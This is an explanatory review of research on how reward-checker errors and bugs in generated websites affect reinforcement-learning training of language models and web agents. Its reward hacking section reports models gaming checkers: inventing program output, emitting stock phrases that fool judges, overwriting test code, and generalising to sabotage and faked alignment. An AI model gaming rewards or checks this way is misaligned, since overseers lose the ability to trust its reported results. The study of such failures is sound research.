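Most bugs on a website are consistent. If the bookstore's "Buy now" button doesn't save orders, every agent that uses it fails, and an agent can learn to avoid it. If the checker counts a draft order as a purchase, an agent can learn to stop at the checkout page.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call such errors systematic, meaning that they depend on the question or on what the model does. They studied these errors using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can check the answers perfectly. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which initially got about one sum in five right. In each run they planted one kind of error in the checker, then tested the trained model on 500 new sums with accurate scoring.

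| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Fails a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Fails correct answers that use a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
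| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends near the normal level. In a plateau, it improves and then stalls well below that level. In a collapse, its true success rate eventually falls. These labels slightly understate the harm from random errors, since OLMo was still 13.5 points below the normal level when the checker marked half of the model's correct answers wrong.

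Systematic false negatives did surprisingly little harm. In an extreme case, a checker failed every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly every answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that confused the language detector. After finding these workarounds, both models improved at the math problems. An agent in a shop with a broken "Buy now" button has a much easier workaround, because it can use the cart on the same page.

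The false positives led to plateaus and collapses in different ways. When the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, the models soon learned to get close. By about step 50 of 500, nearly every answer passed, so the rewards in a group were equal and gave GRPO no learning signal. When the checker rewarded the word "Certainly", the models put it at the start and mostly kept doing the arithmetic properly. When it rewarded "python", they began to write what looked like a Python program and then made up the program's output. In one example, the right answer was 79.637, and the model answered about −33.05 and received full reward.

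### Why the initial error rate didn't predict the outcome

Measuring a checker's error rate before training, and rejecting the checker if the rate was too high, would not have worked in these experiments. One run collapsed completely even though its checker had a very low false positive rate at the start. The checker made no false negatives, so J was close to 1 and learning should have been nearly normal.

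The initial rate only describes how the untrained model behaves. A random error keeps the same rate throughout training, but the rate of a systematic error changes as the model learns to trigger it or avoid it. To predict which of the two will happen, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger:

C = the average true advantage of the rollouts that contain the trigger

"True" means an accurate checker has scored the rollouts. C is positive if rollouts with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group, and negative if they tend to be worse. In the bookstore, the trigger might be opening the checkout page. If four of eight agents open it, three of those four buy the right book, and the other five agents fail, C is about +0.77.

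The researchers repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases as triggers, training OLMo once with each. Four of the results show the pattern well:

| Phrase that earns a reward | Share of answers before training | C | True success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

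The first and last phrases were about equally common before training, so they caused similar error rates. But "to the result" usually appears in a worked solution, so a model that writes it more often is still doing the sum. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the model learned to repeat them over and over without answering. "Let me verify" was also a bad sign, but it was rare enough that the model stopped using it before it did harm.

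Reducing the checker's error rate can even make the outcome worse. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both, it made fewer false positives, but the models did worse, especially OLMo. The errors had previously had no particular direction, but now they steadily pushed the model to guess too high or too low.

The harm also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word "python" during training, so the checker that ruined the other two models did not harm it. When the "python" rule worked only half of the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost normally. Intermittent bugs may therefore be less dangerous in training than consistent ones, although they are harder to find.

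These results come from one arithmetic task with errors the researchers designed. The same three outcomes occurred with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, so they aren't limited to very small models. But the experiment shows only that these outcomes can occur and doesn't measure how often they occur with real checkers.

### What kind of error a website bug is

Most of the bugs described so far are systematic, meaning that the code behind a button or a checker does the same thing whenever an agent takes the same steps from the same starting point. This consistency mostly helps when the bug is a false negative, because the agent can learn to use a working route if there is one. But Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in some area, training there can do no better than plateau, since the checker gives no useful signal.

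False positives are more worrying, and conditional advantage helps to distinguish those likely to cause a plateau from those that could cause a collapse. A checker that passes any agent that opens the checkout page rewards a step that successful agents also take. Training would probably plateau, with an agent that shops competently but never completes the purchase. A checker that passes an agent for doing nothing rewards behaviour that never completes the task. This could cause a collapse if the agent often gives up early.

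Some environment errors look random to the agent, such as those caused by timing problems or by resets that change the prices. The J result is a reasonable guide to these errors, at least until the agent learns to repeat a stored answer.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checker errors, similarly concludes that harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. The review also identifies an intermediate case, in which systematic errors that the policy can't learn to reproduce gradually reduce accuracy or have little effect.

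Many website bugs could belong to that intermediate case. If the checker for one shop out of 500 accepts draft orders, stopping at the checkout earns a reward only in that shop, so the agent is unlikely to adopt it as a general habit. But if a single model wrote all 500 checkers and tends to make the same mistake, the shortcut works in many shops. None of these studies measured how often generated sites share a bug, which may matter more than the average number of bugs per site.

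### How much error training can tolerate

Some researchers say that imperfect rewards hardly matter, while others call them destructive. They have mostly studied different errors.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions in a mathematics training set, so that wrong answers to those questions earned the reward and correct ones did not. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when all rewards were accurate. This agrees with the theory, because flipping 40% of verdicts gives J = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is positive. At 50%, J is zero, and the model learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were flipped, where J was 0.4, so a positive J does not guarantee that a model will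 learn.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises. They randomly selected groups of attempts at the same exercise and reversed every test result in those groups. The final scores stayed within one percentage point of normal with up to 20% of groups reversed and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%.

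A full reversal turns every advantage A in the group into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At p = 0.3 this is 0.4 × A, so the training signal is weaker but still points in the right direction. The calculation depends on drawing new errors each time the exercise comes up. A bug on a website stays the same on every pass through the tasks, so its errors don't average out.

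The results are also less reassuring than the title suggests. The validation set had only 90 problems, and at 20% noise the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Other patterns of error did more damage. Reversing 10% of individual attempts or test results, instead of whole groups, lowered the best scores by roughly three to five points.

Plesner and colleagues also tried a more realistic source of error. They replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a large model as the checker, the best score was 0.871, not far below the 0.900 reached with real tests. With a small model, the best score was 0.704, and it later fell to 0.652 while the rewards the checker gave kept rising. They ran each version only once, but the run with the small checker looks much more like the plateaus and collapses in the arithmetic experiment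 than like random noise. They decline to name a general level of error that training can tolerate, and they say their controlled errors don't represent a checker's persistent blind spots.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute claims that this kind of training tolerates noisy data. They mainly criticise a 2025 experiment by Rulin Shao and co-authors, in which a model trained on mathematics problems with supposedly incorrect reference answers did almost as well as one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly incorrect answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and in others the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent way of writing the answer. With help from GPT-5 Pro, they removed 16.4% of the data and kept 12,769 problems whose reference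 answers were wrong.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong answers gave scores 8 to 10 percentage points lower than training on correct ones. It did no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format. The drop in scores grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as the reference answers, the model performed worse than before training.

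Their second experiment is closer to a generated website because it uses databases and real human mistakes. BIRD is a collection of questions that a model must translate into database queries. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 of its examples and corrected 372. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1% lower than training on the corrected ones. This is strong evidence that ordinary errors can do substantial harm to training, even for large models. However, 62% of the examples were wrong, so the result is weak evidence about sets where only 5 or 10% are wrong.

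The wrong mathematics answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself, so the model could easily reproduce them. It earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on the correct ones, and its answers became less varied. A generated environment could have a similar problem if the agent and the checker's author are versions of the same model. Both might misread "remove the duplicated books" in the same way, and training would reinforce the misreading.

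Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the dispute by distinguishing between kinds of error. Lv and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that followed a model's own mistakes. The distinction is convincing, and it means Zhu and Kang are right about persistent errors but have not refuted the findings about random ones. Zhu and Kang also object that random flips are a poor model of the fixed rules most checkers use, which is a good objection in the case of website checkers.

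Some of the apparent tolerance may also come from the choice of model and test. In Shao and co-authors' work, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, but Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

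### Test suites with real gaps

Nearly all of these experiments used planted errors, but Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied existing ones. The original MBPP exercises have about three tests each, and many incorrect programs pass them. A later project wrote about 105 additional tests per exercise. Zhang trained the same small model on the same 250 exercises, once with the original tests as the checker and once with the additional ones, and repeated this five times. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main predictions and the method of analysis before seeing the results.

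The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new exercises the model trained with them was only 0.20 points behind the other model. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set in advance as acceptable. Two other small models also stayed within that margin.

Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the first model and judged that about 48% were plainly wrong programs. Most of the others had failed because of problems with the additional tests, such as rejecting correct code or using invalid inputs. The wrong programs did not become more common during training. Zhang also trained two of the models for 800 steps instead of 400 and again found no increase, though the data for one of them were too limited to rule it out.

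One reason is that a correct program and an incorrect one get the same advantage if both pass, so training doesn't favor the incorrect one. Training favors incorrect programs only when every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in 12 to 14% of the groups with at least one pass. The mistakes also varied, so there was no common trick for the model to learn. On the exercise with the most persistent false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the untrained models had already been making the same kinds of error. In the arithmetic experiment, by contrast, one word earned the reward on every question.

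This is the best evidence that the natural gaps in a checker can be fairly harmless. But it covers only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which may have been too weak to discover a trick, and exercises that take a few lines of code. A bookstore environment gives an agent far more opportunities to find a trick.

None of the experiments in this dispute trained a web agent. Lv and colleagues used mathematics, Zhang and Rad and colleagues used short Python programs, and Plesner and colleagues added only a small test with science questions. Gupta and Joshi say that researchers have audited the checkers used for agents but have not yet studied how the checkers' errors affect training. The J result should in principle apply to web agents, because it treats a whole answer as one choice and a rollout can be treated the same way. The tolerance figures are less likely to apply, because false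 positives can make up a large share of the rewards on long web tasks even when their rate is low.

### Reward hacking

The models that learned to write "python" were reward hacking by exploiting a deliberately planted error. Researchers have also seen reward hacking with checkers that nobody had sabotaged.

Language models that act as judges are particularly vulnerable. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Yulai Zhao and co-authors in which 94% of a model's outputs became a short stock phrase that the judge accepted as correct. In another experiment, by Li and co-authors, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed. Most of the wrongly accepted answers were empty, and the habit of giving them was established within about 170 steps.

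Checkers made of ordinary code are safer, but they can still reward wrong answers. Helff and co-authors trained models on puzzles that ask for a general rule. The program that checked the answers tested only whether the rule gave each example the right label. Some models learned to list the examples with their labels instead of finding a rule, and from about step 250 the reward and the true success rate diverged. A website checker that checks only the final database has a similar weakness, because this check doesn't show how the data got there.

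The worst results occur when a policy can change the checker. In an experiment by Wu and Tang, a small model eventually did so in 99.9% of its attempts, while solving only 1.2% of the programming problems. Its first tries at changing the checker failed, and it went back to honest solutions for a while before returning to hacking. This return was most likely when honest rewards were scarce. Blocked tasks could therefore make hacking more likely, because a site where half of the tasks are impossible offers fewer honest rewards.

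Models don't always learn to hack when they can. Khalifa and co-authors gave eight models the chance to overwrite the program that tested their code, and only two learned to do it through reinforcement learning alone. In a second experiment, they first trained six models on examples of problem-solving, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six then began to hack within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. A few bad examples can evidently teach a model a trick that it would not have found by itself, though a stronger model may need no examples.

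Reward hacking can also affect behaviour outside the task. In a study published by Anthropic in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in environments that Anthropic had used in production. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to those tasks, for example by cooperating with malicious users, sabotaging code for safety research and pretending to share its developers' goals.

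An ordinary website bug probably wouldn't have this effect. In Anthropic's experiments, the effect depended heavily on how the model understood its own behaviour. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere. Zhang notes that wrong programs that happen to pass a weak test don't have the character of cheating, though the leaky-test study didn't examine whether this prevents wider misbehaviour. An agent that stops at the checkout because a draft order earns full reward may have learned only a bad habit for shopping tasks, whereas writing a completed order straight into the browser's storage is much closer to what Anthropic's model did.

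## Agents trained on unchecked and on repaired sites

A few research groups have trained agents in generated environments of different quality and compared the results. Agents trained on repaired sites did better in most of these comparisons, but in nearly all of them something besides the bugs also differed.

### The same sites with and without repairs

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Chenghao Zhang and colleagues. They divided their 500 generated sites into 350 for training, 75 for choosing settings and 75 for testing, and made sure that the test sites shared no page templates or task conditions with the training sites. They then trained the same small agent under five conditions, for a million steps each:

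- unrepaired sites, with a reward only for completing the task;
- unrepaired sites, with partial credit;
- sites repaired with simple rules, such as "every link needs a target", with partial credit;
- fully repaired sites, with a reward only for completing the task;
- fully repaired sites, with partial credit.

The agent learned poorly on the unrepaired sites. Partial credit helped only a limited amount there, which the researchers attribute to unreliable progress conditions on sites with inconsistent data. Full repair improved learning even without partial credit, and combining the two gave the best final result of the five conditions.

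They also removed parts of their full system one at a time and trained the agent again:

| Part removed | Feasible tasks | Changes to stored data that broke a rule | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 2.8% | 58.7% |
| Feasibility check | 75.6% | 5.2% | 38.5% |
| Partial credit | 94.8% | 2.8% | 42.6% |
| Validation of stored data | 93.9% | 14.3% | 48.1% |
| Consistency check | 84.3% | 6.8% | 48.8% |

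Removing the feasibility check did the most damage. Impossible tasks in the test can't explain the whole drop. Even if the test sites had contained as many blocked tasks as the badly repaired ones, an agent as capable as the original would have scored about

58.7% × (75.6 / 94.8) ≈ 47%

The agent scored only 38.5%, so it had probably learned less as well.

Validation of stored data rejects proposed changes, such as a new order, that break the site's rules. Removing it is a better test of the effect of wrong rewards, because the share of feasible tasks hardly changed. The agent's success rate still fell by more than ten points, so corrupted data can evidently harm an agent even when nearly every task is feasible.

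Removing partial credit lowered performance by 16 points on the same sites. Some of the full system's advantage over unrepaired sites with a plain reward therefore comes from the reward rather than the repairs. The blocked tasks may also have done more harm with PPO than they would have with GRPO and a 0-or-1 reward.

### Results on websites the agent had not seen

Chenghao Zhang and colleagues also tested the agents on three older benchmarks without further training. They used 180 WebArena tasks that an agent can complete from a page's text and structure, 500 tasks from WebShop, a simulated shop, and 560 from MiniWoB++, a collection of short browser exercises.

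| Training | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of generated examples | 11.9% | 30.4% | 39.8% |
| PPO on unrepaired sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| PPO on repaired sites, no partial credit | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| PPO on repaired sites, partial credit | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

Training with the full system beat training on unrepaired sites by 6.2, 14.2 and 16.5 points. If the agent trained on unrepaired sites also received no partial credit, which the researchers don't specify, repair alone accounts for 2.3, 7.6 and 9.6 of those points. The 2.3-point gain on WebArena is within the margin of error. The larger gains are on the two benchmarks that most resemble the generated training sites.

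"Unsuitable" seems too strong a word for the unrepaired sites. The agent trained on them did about as well as one that imitated generated examples, and it presumably completed far more purchases than an agent with random parameters would. It learned something useful even though about half of the tasks on those sites were impossible, but it could have learned much more from repaired sites.

### Planting defects in repaired sites

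A cleaner way to measure the harm is to start with a working site, break one thing and train the agent again. Chenghao Zhang and colleagues did this with several types of defect, using the same agent and training settings each time. For a defect d, they measured

ΔSR(d) = SR(repaired) − SR(d)

where SR is the success rate on held-out tasks.

In the bookstore, one version might lack the button that submits an order, while another shows "TBD" in place of some prices. The largest drops came from defects like the missing button, forms the agent couldn't reach, and success conditions that no action could satisfy. Missing pages and links did serious damage when they cut off a page that a task required. Errors in saving data made partial credit unreliable, which was harmful even when the agent could still move around the site. Nonsensical values were common but often had only a modest effect.

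This is the best available evidence that bugs themselves reduce what a web agent learns, but it doesn't show whether a blocked task is worse than no task. If a broken checkout blocks 20 of a bookstore's 100 tasks, the agent may do worse because it has only 80 useful tasks left, or because failing the other 20 makes it less likely to click the right buttons. Training another agent on the working site with those 20 tasks deleted would separate the two effects. If that agent did no better than the one trained on the broken site, the bug would have reduced learning only by removing useful tasks.

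The researchers don't report that comparison. They also don't plant errors in the checkers to compare the effects of rewarding unfinished work and failing correct work. The experiments on arithmetic suggest that rewarding unfinished work would be worse, but nobody has shown this for a web agent.

On unrepaired sites, most of the agent's failures were attributed to impossible tasks or invalid changes to the data. After repair, most were attributed to the agent's own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong button or skipping a step. These attributions somewhat overstate the site's role, because any failure on a blocked task counts as the site's fault, even if the agent would also have failed on a working site.

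### Random failures added during training

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes experiments that added random failures to tools that agents call directly. During training, any call could return a message that the tool was unavailable. The researchers then tested the agents with tools that always worked. Occasional failures barely changed the final success rate of a three-billion-parameter model. Frequent failures made training slower and less stable, because the agent completed too few tasks to earn useful rewards.

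Some developers add faults to training environments on purpose. According to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), a model trained this way did as well as or slightly better than one trained the usual way on standard benchmarks, and much better when the test environment also had faults. Its developers gradually made the faults more difficult. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes a similar method that uses failed, truncated and misleading responses.

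These results fit the theory that random errors mostly slow learning. But a visible error message lets the agent try again or choose another tool. An agent on a bookstore site that displays "order placed" without saving the order gets no warning, and the fault occurs every time. Realistic faults may make an agent more robust, as long as the checker still detects success.

### InfiniteWeb's sites and Claude Code's

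Ziyun Zhang and colleagues tested a much larger agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which works from screenshots. They trained one copy on 600 tasks from InfiniteWeb's sites and another on 600 tasks from sites built by the coding agent Claude Code. GPT-5 wrote the code in both cases, and the GRPO settings were the same. The results are averages of three runs:

| Benchmark | Before training | After Claude Code's sites | After InfiniteWeb's sites |
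|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 24.5% | 25.2% (+0.7) | 31.4% (+6.9) |
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 23.0% | 23.7% (+0.7) | 28.7% (+5.7) |
| MobileWorld (mobile apps) | 6.4% | 5.1% (−1.3) | 10.3% (+3.9) |

Training on Claude Code's sites had almost no effect. The 0.7-point gains were smaller than the usual variation between runs, about one point on the first two benchmarks. The researchers conclude that improvement depends on the quality of the training data rather than the quantity.

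That conclusion is plausible, but quality here includes more than the absence of bugs. InfiniteWeb's sites had 12.6 pages on average, against 4.9 for Claude Code's, and their functions were more complete. More pages allow longer and more varied tasks. The researchers also don't describe how they obtained the tasks and checkers for Claude Code's sites. If those checkers gave less partial credit, that could have made a large difference. GRPO can learn only from tasks on which the agent's attempts receive different scores. In a separate test on 4,000 InfiniteWeb tasks, partial credit raised the number of such tasks from 174 to 767.

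The measured difference in bugs also looks too small to explain the difference in training results by itself. InfiniteWeb's sites scored about 14 points higher than Claude Code's on WebGen-Bench's functional tests, but training on them produced about ten times as large a gain on OSWorld. Bugs can compound over a long task, so a modest difference between sites could have a larger effect in training, but differences in pages, tasks and rewards could matter just as much.

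An environment with fewer features isn't necessarily worse for training. In *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* (2026), an agent trained in a "Lite" version of the mobile environment MobileGym succeeded on 55.48% of tasks in the full version, 3.87 points more than an agent trained in the full version. This result makes the difference in page count a less obvious explanation, although a reduced version of a carefully built environment is very different from a collection of small, incomplete websites.

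Ziyun Zhang and colleagues also built sites without InfiniteWeb's loop of tests and repairs, but they did not train an agent on them. Removing the loop lowered the overall WebGen-Bench score by three points according to one of their tables and by five according to their text. Training agents on both versions of the sites, with the same tasks and checkers, would have isolated the effect of bugs much better and shown how much the loop contributes to learning.

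### Agents that improved despite the bugs

Agent World Model is the strongest evidence that buggy environments can still be useful for training. Most of its sampled environments had bugs, but Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues improved three Qwen3 models by training them with GRPO on 3,315 tasks in 526 of these environments.

They compared the results with EnvScaler and with environments that GPT-5 simulated. The benchmarks were BFCLv3, which tests function calls, τ²-bench, which consists of customer-service conversations, and MCP-Universe, which uses real online services. The table gives the overall success rate or score in per cent:

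| Benchmark and model size | Before training | Agent World Model | EnvScaler | Simulated by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3, 4B | 54.9 | 64.5 | 54.1 | 55.5 |
| BFCLv3, 8B | 53.8 | 65.9 | 36.8 | 52.5 |
| BFCLv3, 14B | 61.3 | 70.2 | – | 67.7 |
| τ²-bench, 4B | 15.8 | 22.6 | 29.0 | 13.7 |
| τ²-bench, 8B | 26.4 | 33.5 | 39.4 | 31.3 |
| τ²-bench, 14B | 36.7 | 39.0 | – | 31.4 |
| MCP-Universe, 4B | 6.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
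| MCP-Universe, 8B | 6.7 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| MCP-Universe, 14B | 8.4 | 12.3 | – | 10.6 |

Training in Agent World Model's environments improved every model on every benchmark, although the smallest gain, half a point on MCP-Universe, could easily be chance. Most of the environments had bugs, but the models still learned. However, most of the sampled tasks could be completed, so this result doesn't show what would happen if bugs blocked half the tasks, as they did on the unrepaired websites.

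The choice of checker also affected how much agents learned from the same imperfect environments. In the main experiment, GPT-5 made the final decision using a program's report and could attribute a failure to the environment. With the program alone, the 4B model's BFCLv3 score was 55.7%, less than a point above its score before training. On τ²-bench, the 4B and 14B models did worse than before training, although the 8B model improved. A language model without the program's report also generally gave much weaker results than the two combined. Agents learned far more when the scoring took account of the environments' faults, but the program alone also gave no partial credit, so its errors may not fully explain the difference.

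EnvScaler's rate of blocked tasks was roughly four times Agent World Model's, but training on EnvScaler gave better results on τ²-bench, by about six points for both model sizes. Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the existing tasks from which EnvScaler builds its environments may overlap with that benchmark. Their Agent World Model environments also contain no conversations, which τ²-bench requires. Training on relevant tasks may therefore matter more than avoiding blocked ones.

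EnvScaler's 8B model also did better on the part of BFCLv3 that tests whether a model invents function calls, scoring 90% to Agent World Model's 71%. But its score on simpler function calls fell from about 60% before training to 34% after. These results would fit a model that declines to call functions too often. Blocked tasks could encourage this, but so could other parts of EnvScaler's training, which combined imitation with reinforcement learning. EnvScaler also used only 191 environments, though Agent World Model still did better on BFCLv3 and MCP-Universe when both used the same number.

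The number of environments can matter more than their individual quality, so ten flawless sites might well be worse for training than several hundred with an occasional broken button. When the researchers trained the 4B model on ten of their environments, its performance fell severely, probably because it adapted too closely to them. Its performance improved substantially with 100 environments and further with 526.

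### Simulated and copied environments

In a simulated environment, a language model generates the site's responses, so there is no site code to contain bugs. When the agent adds a book to the cart, the model writes the response that a real shop might give. *EnvScaler* (2026) argues that models used this way tend to make things up and contradict themselves, and don't reliably keep track of the environment's state. For example, the model might confirm that *Emma* is in the cart and later describe the cart as empty.

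The results in the table support this argument. Agents trained in the simulated environments, which used the same tasks and functions as Agent World Model, got lower overall scores on all three benchmarks at every model size. On τ²-bench, two of the three models did worse after training than before. Code with some bugs apparently trained agents better than a simulation did. The checker may have contributed, since a simulation has no real database for a program to inspect.

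Training on copies of real websites also improved agents, even though many of the checkers were faulty. Chae and colleagues trained two small models on successful rollouts from 97 of VeriEnv's sites. On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 7.9% to 13.9% and Llama-3.2-3B's from 3.0% to 12.7%. On live websites, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 13.2% to 20.5% and Llama-3.2-3B's from 11.4% to 24.6%. Chae and colleagues didn't compare these results with training on unrepaired copies, so the gains don't show how much the debugging helped.

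The same researchers compared practice on a copied site with PAE, an earlier method in which the agent practises on the original site and a model judges its attempts. Practice on the copies, where programs checked the attempts, led to larger and steadier gains. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) similarly reports that agents trained in generated copies of apps did 3.27% better on unseen real tasks than agents trained in the real apps, where rewards relied on unreliable visual signals. An agent can learn more from a copied shop than from the real one, despite the bugs that copying introduces, if its purchases are scored more accurately in the copy.

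## Finding and repairing faults before training

Developers can find and fix many faults in a generated site before any agent trains on it, but each check reveals only some kinds. Running an online bookstore's code reveals crashes, and testing its functions reveals some wrong results. Neither reveals an "Add to cart" button that does nothing, because finding that fault requires opening the page and clicking the button.

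### Running the code and returning the errors

Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues used the cheapest method for Agent World Model, whose environments consist of databases and functions without web pages:

1. GPT-5 writes one component, such as the database or the code for the functions.
2. The system runs that component by itself.
3. If an error occurs, the system sends GPT-5 the error message and the faulty code, and GPT-5 writes a new version.
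4. The system runs the new version, and gives up after five rounds.

The function code ran at the first attempt in 86.8% of cases. If the other 13.2% all ran at the second attempt, the average number of attempts would be

0.868 × 1 + 0.132 × 2 ≈ 1.13

which is the average that the researchers report. Mistakes that produce an error message are evidently easy for the model to correct.

Many mistakes don't produce one:

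```python
def place_order(cart):
    total = sum(book["price"] for book in cart)
    return {"status": "order placed", "total": total}   # never saves the order
```

This function runs, so GPT-5 gets no error message that would prompt it to fix the bug. That helps explain why inspectors still found bugs in most of Agent World Model's environments. The researchers also accepted up to 10% errors at each stage to save money. They say that a stricter limit, or a coding agent such as Claude Code, would produce better environments but cost more.

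### Tests derived from the tasks

InfiniteWeb tests what the code does as well as whether it runs. For a bookstore, the process would go like this:

1. GPT-5 writes eight to ten tasks, such as "buy a book under $20".
2. It derives from them the kinds of data the site needs (books, carts, orders) and the functions that every page will use, such as `addToCart`.
3. It fills the catalogue and makes sure that some books cost less than $20.
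4. It writes the functions and the tests in parallel, using the same catalogue for both.
5. The system runs the tests. When one fails, GPT-5 receives the test, the expected and actual results and the relevant code, and writes a fix.
6. The system runs the tests again, and stops when they all pass or after eight rounds.

Ziyun Zhang and colleagues give an example from a site that sells industrial equipment. Nine of its ten tests passed in the first round, including one that requested a quote for three forklifts. The test for scheduling a product demonstration failed with the message "Demo request should be submitted". GPT-5 found that `submitDemoRequest()` returned nothing instead of a confirmation, and rewrote the function. All ten tests passed in the second round.

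Most sites needed one to three rounds, and only 1.5% still had unfixed problems after eight. This shows that GPT-5 can usually satisfy tests that it wrote itself, but the tests are fairly lenient. The instructions tell GPT-5 to concentrate on successful scenarios and to write tests that run in Node.js, a program that executes JavaScript outside a browser. The tests therefore call the site's functions directly, without opening a page. Adapted to the bookstore, the example in the instructions looks like this:

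```javascript
const result = shop.addToCart("emma", 2);
const cart = shop.getCart(result.cartId);
assert(cart.total > 0, "Total should be positive");
```

If *Emma* costs $15, this test passes whether the total is $30 or $3,000. It also passes if the button on the book's page doesn't call `addToCart`.

The paper's main text describes a stricter kind of test. If the catalogue contains products at $29.99 and $45.00, the test checks that a search for items under $50 returns exactly those two. But the instructions in the appendix forbid GPT-5 from writing expected return values into a test. A test could instead compute the right answer from the catalogue, but the example in the instructions doesn't do that.

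Ziyun Zhang and colleagues report two figures for the loop's effect on the WebGen-Bench score. Without the loop, the score falls from 85.6% to 80.6% in the main text, but only to 82.6% in an appendix table. They repeat the five-point drop in the main text of the version published by the Association for Computational Linguistics.

The smaller figure is probably right, because it agrees with the paper's own significance test. Each version ran three times, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.2 points. A gap of 3.0 points gives

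t = 3.0 / √(1.4²/3 + 1.2²/3) ≈ 2.82

which is the value in the appendix. With the same standard deviations, a gap of 5.0 points would have given about 4.7.

Either figure is modest for a step that the researchers call crucial. Without the loop, InfiniteWeb's sites still scored about as well as those built by Codex, so most of its advantage over weaker tools must have another source, probably the shared description of data and functions. However, WebGen-Bench also tests colours and layout, which the loop can't improve, so the gain on the functions that tasks depend on may be larger than the gain in the overall score.

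### Whether only the task functions have to work

InfiniteWeb aims for task-centric correctness, meaning that only the parts of a site an agent uses need to be correct. It argues that an agent's tasks and policy limit it to a small part of the site, and that "correctness outside this subspace does not contribute to the learning signal".

The argument works well for pages that the tasks don't need, such as a bookstore's gift-card page. Ignoring those pages also makes testing practical, since testing ten tasks is much easier than testing every possible use of the site.

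The difficulty is that the part of the site an agent uses depends on its policy as well as its tasks, while the tests cover only the successful way of doing each task. An agent in training often does something else. If it has a 10% chance of leaving the expected path at each of ten steps, the chance that it follows the path to the end is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The real chance is often lower. Before Ziyun Zhang and colleagues trained the model UI-TARS-1.5-7B, it completed only 7.4% of InfiniteWeb's tasks in their evaluation, so most of its attempts either left the successful path or stopped before the end.

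A fault away from the expected path does no harm if it only affects an attempt that would have failed anyway. It does some harm if it breaks another reasonable route, such as a "Buy now" button. It can also damage the stored data, so that the agent fails even after returning to the right path:

```javascript
cart.total += book.price * quantity;
```

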